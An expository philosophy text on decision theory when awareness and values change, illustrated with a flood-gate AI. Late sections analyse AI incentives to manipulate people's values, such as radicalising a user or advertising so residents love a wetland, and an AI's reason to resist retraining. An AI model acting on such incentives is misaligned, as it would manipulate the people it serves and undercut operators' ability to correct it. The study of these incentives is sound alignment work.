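The two cases have the same structure and the same initial probabilities, so no rule that depends only on these can be right about both. Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, you would be astonished to hear of another tenant in a small flat that you know well, but not in a large shared house. Those attitudes could determine the new probabilities. This explanation is less useful for the wetland, since designers without a concept of ecological value may have had no attitude to it. Mahtani sets radically new concepts aside as controversial.

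*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to these examples by separating two stages, in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and only then extends its beliefs. In the gate example, the first stage could settle that the wetland's death is one of the things that can happen in light rain. The designers would then know which ratios to preserve.

Steele and Stefánsson think no general rule of this kind exists. The woman going to the cinema might consider its owner simple-minded. Once she realizes that films differ in how difficult their language is, she expects the film to use easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she raises the probability of a thriller relative to that of a comedy. She already had most of the premises but could not draw the conclusion without the new distinction.

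A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split the woman's change of mind into a growth in awareness, which preserves the ratios, and an ordinary update, which changes them. In the model of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), reverse Bayesianism holds exactly when the second step changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be odd in the cinema case, because the woman receives no new evidence.

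### What an agent can expect of its later self

An agent can sometimes predict that its awareness will grow without knowing what it will discover. For these cases, Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle called *Awareness Reflection*. Under this principle, if the agent is sure that the only change will be a growth in awareness, its current probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

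In their example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give sunshine and cloud a probability of 0.4 each, and leave 0.2 for some weather you haven't thought of. You expect that when you think of it, your probabilities for sunshine and cloud will become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, and you consider these equally likely. The average is still 0.4 for both, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because one of the two will become three times as likely as the other.

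Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the gate's AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a survey of the valley will lead it to give heavy rain a probability of 0.5. But given that the survey has this result, its present probability for heavy rain is 0.7. It would consider these three tickets fair:

| Ticket pays | If | Price |
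|---|---|---|
| $1 | the survey has this result and heavy rain falls | $0.35 |
| $0.70 | the survey has a different result | $0.35 |
| $0.20 | the survey has this result | $0.10 |

The AI pays 80 cents in total. If the survey has a different result, it collects 70 cents. If the survey has this result, it collects 20 cents, and the bookmaker then offers it 50 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if heavy rain falls. The AI considers that price fair too. The promise cancels the first ticket, so the AI again has 70 cents and has lost 10 cents.

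A parallel principle for preferences is that an agent should not expect greater awareness alone to reverse its preference between two acts. If the designers expect to prefer an open gate once they understand the valley better, they should prefer it now. Neither principle applies if something else, such as a mind-altering drug, will distort the agent's judgment. Changes of taste raise separate questions.

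### Splitting a proposition

In Jeffrey's framework, the designers can split "the gate is closed in light rain" into two propositions, one in which the wetland survives and one in which it dies. The desirability of the original proposition is still the average of the desirabilities of its parts. But Jeffrey's formula doesn't determine whether the designers should keep that average and adjust the parts to fit it, or value the parts anew and let the average change.

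As Mahtani explains, Bradley argues that an agent who merely finds its categories too coarse has no reason to change its attitudes to the coarse propositions themselves. Under refinement, old propositions therefore keep their probabilities, and under expansion, only the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Bradley wants to conserve earlier preferences in the same spirit.

This is plausible for probabilities, and it gives the right forecast for the gate, but it is less plausible for desirabilities. The closed gate in light rain had a value of 10, but the wetland dies in a third of these cases, and those cases have a value of 2. To keep the average at 10, the designers would have to give the other two thirds a value of 14. But nobody has discovered that dry fields, a full reservoir and a healthy wetland are better than they seemed. It is more natural to keep the value of 10 for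 that case and let the average fall to 7.33.

Which is right depends on what the designers meant by the 10. If they were picturing a good result with no hidden costs, the 10 belongs to the case in which the wetland survives. If they meant an average over everything that might happen, including harms they couldn't name, it belongs to the coarse proposition, and the case without the harm must be worth more than 10. Bradley's rule allows the first reading, since he speaks only of the "mere fact" that the old categories were too coarse, and the ecologist supplied a further reason. But in that case the rule no longer determines the new values.

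### The expected gain from refinement

London and Mohseni let the value of a coarse proposition change, but require that the agent not expect it to rise or fall on average. They use this to show that an agent should often refine its values before it acts.

The bounded agent has a list of acts and assigns a probability and a utility to each proposition it has considered. A *refinement* splits an act A into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are distinctions the agent had not considered. For example, the agent might split "open the gate" into opening it slowly and opening it quickly. Repeating this operation can divide an act into any finite number of parts.

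The agent doesn't know in advance what it will find, so it has probabilities for the possible results. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two parts after refinement, and let q be the probability of the first part given A. The *refinement reflection principle* says that

U₀(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂]

where U₀(A) is the current value of A and E is the average over the results the agent thinks possible. The agent must also give some probability to finding that u₁ and u₂ differ, and q must be strictly between 0 and 1. The main theorem is that if A is at least as good as every other act now, the expected value of the best act after refinement is strictly greater than the value of A.

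The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater if they differ. By the reflection principle, the expected average equals the current value of A, so the expected value of the better part must be higher.

Suppose opening the gate is worth 0.5 and no other act is better. The AI thinks these two results of refinement are equally likely, and that in each case the two parts are equally probable:

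| Result | Open slowly | Open quickly | Average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed makes no difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The wetland needs a slow flow | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The expected value of the best choice is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so refinement is worth 0.15. London and Mohseni compare this to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility.

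When refinement uses resources, the rule is to continue as long as the AI expects the next refinement to gain at least as much as those resources are worth. If successive refinements are worth 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02 and each uses resources worth 0.05, the AI should make two, for a net gain of 0.11. This rule assumes that each refinement is worth less than the one before. If the first were worth 0.01 and the second 0.2, the AI would make neither, even though making both would give a net gain of 0.11. It is also hard to see how an agent could estimate the value of a distinction it hasn't yet drawn, unless similar distinctions have proved useful before.

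Refinement can help when two values have no common measure. If opening is better for the wetland and closing is better for the harvest, the AI may discover that a slow release at night is better for both the wetland and the harvest than either option. It can then choose the slow release without deciding how much grain a wetland is worth. The theorem for this case establishes only that such a discovery has a positive probability, if the agent's uncertainty allows for it.

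Two parties can gain in a similar way. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each expects half of it. They then realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about. The general theorem assumes that the parties reach the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Both parties' expected payoffs then rise if they might turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing.

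The proof of the bargaining theorem relies on the claim that neither party can lose when more agreements become possible. This is false for Nash's solution in general. If the chosen deal gave both parties 75 and a new one gives them 100 and 70, the product of their gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the solution can move to the new deal and the second party loses 5. The theorem's conclusion may still hold, because its bargaining problem is more symmetrical than this example, but the proof needs a different argument.

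### What the theorem assumes

The AI gains the 0.15 only if it can choose between the parts. Suppose the distinction is instead between water that reaches the wetland and water that soaks into the ground before it gets there, and the AI can't control which happens. The AI then knows more about what opening the gate involves, but opening it is still worth 0.5. Such a distinction is useful only if it changes the average enough to make a different act better.

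The 0.5 also depends on what the AI expects to do. If it already plans to compare the two speeds and use the better one, Jeffrey's formula gives "I open the gate" a desirability of 0.65 even before any refinement. The 0.5 is correct only if the AI would open the gate without comparing the speeds and is equally likely to use either one. The theorem therefore needs probabilities for the agent's own acts, which Spohn and Levi reject, and those probabilities must not yet reflect the choice that refinement will make possible.

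The reflection principle is also demanding. Suppose engineers have usually overrated their plans before anyone studied the side effects. The AI values opening the gate at 0.5, but expects an average of only 0.3 after a study. Suppose also that the study is equally likely to value the two speeds at 0.3 each or at 0.5 and 0.1. The expected value of the better speed is then 0.4, so refinement seems to make things worse, and the AI might avoid the study to preserve an estimate that it expects to be too high. The principle requires the AI to lower the 0.5 to 0.3 now, which makes the study worth 0.1. But a real system may store its values separately from its record of past errors and never compare them.

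Bolker's theorem also requires a ranking of a complete atomless algebra, most of which the bounded agent has never considered. London and Mohseni define the bounded agent's numbers as the unbounded agent's, restricted to the coarse propositions. But then each coarse value is already the exact average of its parts, so a closed gate in light rain would have been worth 7.33 all along, and the designers' 10 would have been wrong. A principle about *expected* averages makes sense only if the bounded agent's numbers are estimates, and Bolker's theorem does not show where those estimates come from.

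Bolker's theorem does not give a unique utility, which also affects the reflection principle. Suppose an act is worth 0.5, on a scale where the tautology is worth 0, and the agent thinks refinement is equally likely to raise this to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The principle holds, because the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5. The rotation with c = 1 turns the act's value into 0.33 and the two possible refined values into 0.44 and 0.17. Their average is 0.31, so the principle fails. It holds again if the probabilities of the two results change to 0.6 and 0.4, as the rotation requires, but London and Mohseni keep these probabilities in a separate model. A designer who infers values from preferences and takes the probabilities from another source could therefore satisfy the principle under one description of the agent and violate it under another.

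### Placeholders for values nobody has thought of

A designer who expects surprises can include a *catch-all*, a proposition such as "something happens that we have not thought of". London and Mohseni use a catch-all act, so that discovering a new act counts as refining an old one. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement and that catch-alls are legitimate. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of *every* other way the world might be, because it does not grasp the full set of possibilities. They accept a catch-all that covers only what the agent suspects it has left out.

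Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favor spraying given each result she can describe, but reject it overall because she fears results she can't. If she gives the describable results a probability of 0.9 and thinks spraying is better by 10 units on average if one of them occurs, she must think it worse by more than 90 units on average if her catch-all is true. If her probability for the describable results is 0.7, just over 23 units is enough. We can't tell from her choice alone which pair of numbers is right.

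The policy-maker may also draw on past experience, giving the catch-all a negative value because they think the unforeseen effects of major technologies have mostly been harmful. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø in later work instead interpret the value of a catch-all as how much the agent likes being surprised. That interpretation may suit a visitor to an arts festival, but a designer has little reason to make the gate's AI like surprises.

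The value the designers give to unforeseen results can decide what the AI does. Suppose opening the gate is worth 5.2 and closing it 4, counting only the results the designers have thought of. Opening sends water into land that nobody has surveyed, so they put the probability of something unforeseen at 10% if the gate is open and 2% if it is closed. If they value the unforeseen at −5, opening is worth 4.18 and closing 3.82, so the AI opens the gate. If they value it at −10, opening is worth 3.68 and closing 3.72, so the AI closes the gate. A catch-all with the same probability and value for both acts would not change the choice.

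Savage's framework can include a catch-all outcome, but state neutrality requires the designers to rank "something unforeseen" against a flood the same way in every state, even though unforeseen events in a storm may be much worse than those in a drought. The states must also be independent of whether the gate is opened, so the designers would need a state in which opening it has an unforeseen effect and closing it doesn't. In Jeffrey's framework, "the gate is open and something unforeseen happens" has its own probability and desirability, as does the corresponding proposition with the gate closed. When the ecologist describes a new harm, the designers can split the relevant proposition and compare their earlier estimate with the values they now give its parts.

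Neither framework determines whether they should start with −5 or −10. They could look up how past surprises turned out, but such records contain only effects that somebody recognized as good or bad at the time. Before the ecologist came, the engineers would have logged every night that dried out the wetland as a night when they saved water.

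## Values that people or agents will come to hold

After reading the ecologist's report, the residents know what the wetland is and what it does, but most of them still care more about farmland. Suppose the gate's AI can keep a strip of land by the river dry enough to farm, or let it become a wetland. The residents now value the strip at 5 as farmland and 2 as wetland. In other valleys, people who lived beside a new wetland often grew fond of it, so the AI estimates a 0.7 chance that the residents will come to value theirs at 9 and a 0.3 chance that they will still value it at 2. Under these predicted values, the wetland's expected value is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

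The residents already have all the concepts they need, and only their values change. London and Mohseni set such transformations aside because their model covers agents who work out more precisely what they already value.

### Where a future taste fits

In Savage's framework, the two states are that the residents would grow fond of a wetland if they lived beside one, and that they wouldn't. The designers could include the residents' taste in the outcomes, which would then be "farmland", "a wetland that the residents love" and "a wetland that they don't love". Five of the nine acts then make no sense, including the constant act that gives a loved wetland in the state in which nobody would grow fond of it. If the outcomes are just "farmland" and "wetland", all four acts make sense, but a wetland is worth more in the state in which the residents would grow fond of it, which violates state neutrality.

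The designers could instead make the taste a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for Ulysses, who must decide whether to have himself tied to the mast before he sails past the sirens. The states are what he will want when he reaches their island, which works because he will hear the song and want to stay whether or not he is tied up. But the residents are much more likely to come to love wetlands if they have one (say, with probability 0.7 rather than 0.1), so their taste depends on the act and can't be one of Savage's states.

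In Jeffrey's framework, "the strip becomes a wetland and the residents come to love it" is an ordinary proposition. Its probability can depend on what the AI does, but its desirability comes from the AI's current ranking. If the designers rank a loved wetland no higher than an unloved one, letting the strip flood is worth 2. If they adopt the residents' future value of 9, it is worth 6.9. If they choose 5, because they want people to be happy with their surroundings but think the valley needs grain, it is worth 4.1. All three rankings can satisfy Bolker's axioms, so the designers still have to decide whose values count.

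### Present values, later values or a mixture

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book on this problem, asks which values a person should use when her values may change. The possible answers lead to different choices for the strip of land, assuming that everyone goes on valuing farmland at 5:

| Rule | Farmland | Wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 5 | 2 |
| Later values | 5 | 6.9 |
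| Equal mixture of the two | 5 | 4.45 |

Choosing by present values gives the wrong answer in some simple cases. Suppose Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a trip to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so he shouldn't buy it. We can explain this without saying that his basic values change. He values physical pleasure throughout his life, but the things that give him pleasure change. The outcome he values is therefore better described as "a trip he enjoys" than as "a trip to the theme park".

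Pettigrew objects that using the outcome "people get what they value at the time" for every change of taste gives present values too little weight. For example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now prefers conservation, which gives her some room to direct her own work. Police work would lead her to value conformity more, and would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. The rule therefore requires her to join the police, however much her values would change.

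An agent can also come to approve of choices that seem clearly wrong. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about age forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child so much that she prefers having had that child to having had any other.

Another suggestion is to follow the values a person *wants* to have. For example, a resident might wish she cared more about wetlands. Pettigrew replies that these higher-order values can change too, often together with the ordinary ones, so the same question arises for them.

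His own solution is a weighted average. For each possible future s, the person averages the utilities that she has at different times in that future:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + …

The weights α add up to 1. The agent then calculates each act's expected value using only her present probabilities. Pettigrew treats beliefs differently from values because all her selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if she uses her best current estimate. A later self can complain, however, if she ignores what it values.

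Suppose Aneri values police work at 3 now but would value it at 10 as an officer, and she values conservation at 5 in either case. She should join the police if her present values have a weight below 5/7. For the residents, the wetland is better if their present values have a weight below about 0.39.

These calculations need a common utility scale for different selves. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary at each time, so the residents' choices don't show that a future utility of 9 is greater than a present utility of 5. Pettigrew thinks strengths of desire are real psychological quantities that we can compare by using further evidence. Someone who thinks utilities only summarize preferences has no such quantities to compare.

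The result can also depend on how finely the designers describe the outcomes. Suppose residents who grow fond of the wetland will value it at 10 without mosquitoes and 0 with them. They will be 90% sure that it has none, so they will value it at 9. The AI thinks the chance of mosquitoes is 50%. If the outcome is simply "wetland", the AI uses the residents' 9. If the outcomes specify whether there are mosquitoes, the AI weights the 10 and the 0 by its own probabilities and gets 5. The wetland's predicted value then falls from 6.9 to 4.1, below farmland's.

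Pettigrew's example of the problem is a decision about whether to adopt a child. Adopting scores 2 on a coarse description and 0 on a finer one, while not adopting scores 1. But the draft's numbers include a one-in-three chance that the parent becomes certain of the child's temperament and is wrong, which conflicts with his assumption that the parent learns correctly from evidence. With consistent probabilities, adopting scores 2 on both descriptions. The mosquito example doesn't have this flaw, because the later residents' beliefs do differ from the AI's.

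His remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that no past, present or possible future self would assign them different utilities if it knew more. Savage's requirement that outcomes include everything that matters to an agent would then extend to everything that might ever matter to any of its later selves.

### Values that nobody can assess in advance

Paul (2015) argues in *Transformative Choice* that people can't assess some future values in advance. Her main example is becoming a parent. According to a review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument is that someone who chooses by how good her future life would be for her has to know what that life would be like. If the experience is radically new, she can find this out only by having it, so she can't give it a value beforehand or compare it with the alternatives. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019)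 describes this as a hole in the person's model of the decision.

Sebo and Paul (2019) separate this problem from the question of whether to defer to foreseeable preferences. Even if the AI knew for certain that the residents would come to value the wetland at 9, it would still need to know how much weight to give that future value.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that we can reformulate decision theory to handle such cases. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite doesn't know how much she will like it, but she can treat her future utility as something she is uncertain about and estimate it from how much other people like Vegemite. Paul objects that a person who makes a major life choice from statistics about others is not choosing authentically. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*,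 thinks her argument has some force, but only in a narrow set of cases, such as trying a new taste when it is safe and nothing else important is at stake. Paul's conclusion about parenthood also applies only to people who decide based on what being a parent would be like, and not, for example, to a couple who decide based on wanting an heir for their farm.

The objection about authenticity is weaker against the gate's AI, because the AI isn't choosing how to live its own life. It can use statistics from other valleys as a water engineer would. But those statistics come from people who have already been changed by living beside a wetland. They are evidence about what people will later value, but they can't show that those later values should count. There are also no such statistics for anything that nobody has lived with yet.

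### The incentive to change what people value

If the AI's score depends on later values, the AI can raise its score by raising the 0.7 probability that residents come to love the wetland. When that probability is p, the wetland scores 2 + 7p. An advertising campaign that raised p to 0.95 would raise the score from 6.9 to 8.65, so the AI should run it if the expense lowers the score by less than 1.75, even if the campaign does nothing for the wetland itself.

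The same difficulty arises with *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses a concern raised by Paul and Sunstein that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the incentive formally. It extends the Markov decision process by adding the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a can change both the environment state s and θ, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate any step, including those where the person's cognitive state is not θ.

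In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and each step is scored by the values he holds at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. An AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the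 long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it.

Planning less far ahead is not a reliable solution. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less, and only an AI with a longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
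|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that makes the final judgment more favorable |
| The person at the start | Can lock in the starting values |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up changes for the better that the AI could bring about, and can still reward bad influence |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
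| The person now, looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, none of which may find the result worse than doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

They think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the first objective. Language models trained on human comparisons are closer to the second, because people judge each response after it is finished.

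An AI that goes by a person's starting values can have reason to influence that person. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and draws him back into conspiracy theories if he happens to recover. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that goes by his starting values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where his reward is −10 per step by his new values.

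The last objective in the table is the most cautious. If doing nothing leaves the strip as farmland, the gate's AI can't flood it, because the present residents value a wetland at 2 and farmland at 5. It could flood a piece of waste ground if residents with either set of values would be at least as happy with the result.

Carroll and colleagues also consider adding θ to the environment state and using a single reward function. They find that this either amounts to the first objective in the table or leaves the choice of objective open. Designers using Savage's framework had the same difficulty, since after writing a taste into their table they still had to decide what utility to give a wetland that people love.

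The rewards alone can't settle the choice either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she favors it once she has energy. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories, yet many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob. No rule that uses only the rewards can give both verdicts.

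Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that one could object that the model leaves out something that matters. A Jeffrey ranking can include how a change in values came about. If the designers value the wetland at 9 when residents grow to love it by living beside it, but at 2 when the AI's advertising persuades them to love it, the campaign adds nothing to the 6.9 and the AI has no reason to pay for it. The designers would then have to decide which influences are acceptable, and the AI would have to work out why each resident changed her mind.

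*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, an AI should follow some shifts and ignore others, depending on what caused them. Someone's later answers should count if they reflect better-formed preferences, but perhaps not if she has stopped weighing all the information. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies deliberately influencing human judges so that their comparisons fit the preference model a training method assumes. This could make a reward model more accurate if it changes only how the judges answer, so developers would have to check that the judges' values stay the same.

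*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes controlling the path that people's preferences take over time. It distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, all of which change through interaction, including interaction with AI. On this view, an aligned system keeps these changes coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and leads to values that people endorse on reflection. These criteria give designers more to measure than satisfaction does. But an AI can also influence what people endorse on reflection, so an AI that maximized this endorsement would still have an incentive to influence it.

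An AI's own objective can change too. Suppose the gate's AI now counts only the harvest, and the operators plan to retrain it to count the wetland as well. The harvest will score 8 and the wetland 1 without retraining, or 6 and 5 with it. By the AI's present objective, retraining lowers its score from 8 to 6, so it has a reason to resist. If it instead uses whatever objective it will have later, retraining raises its score from 8 to 11, but being retrained to give every result a score of 100 would raise it further. Dewey's agents, which learn their utility function from evidence, avoid both problems if they treat retraining as evidence about a fixed target and can't forge that evidence. But if the target is what the residents want, it may change.

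### People who are not yet born

The objective could also include the values of future generations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could stand for the combined preferences of a society, which change as its members change. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones.

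In either framework, the AI needs only probabilities for what the valley's later inhabitants will value, and doesn't need to know who will be born. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two relevant projects from 2024. ProgressGym, by Qiu and colleagues, uses historical data on moral views to guide decisions about the future. Klassen and colleagues assess how satisfied each group is over a whole course of events rather than at a single moment, so their objective may need a record of the past.

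The length of time an objective covers can determine how much weight future people's values get. Suppose the present residents value the wetland at 2 and their values apply for 30 years, after which a new generation values it at 6.9 on average. Over 50 years, the wetland's average value is (30 × 2 + 20 × 6.9) / 50, or about 4, and the AI keeps the farmland. Over 100 years, the average is about 5.4, and the AI floods the strip. Extending the objective from 50 years to 100 lowers the weight of present values from 0.6 to 0.3, which the designer may not notice.

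What the AI does now also affects what the next generation will value. Suppose children who grow up beside the fields will come to value farmland at 8, instead of 5. If the AI scores each outcome by the values people would later hold, farmland then beats the wetland by 8 to 6.9. But this compares how attached two different groups would become to the places where they grew up. If each group prefers its own surroundings, a survey taken in fifty years would support whichever decision the AI had made.
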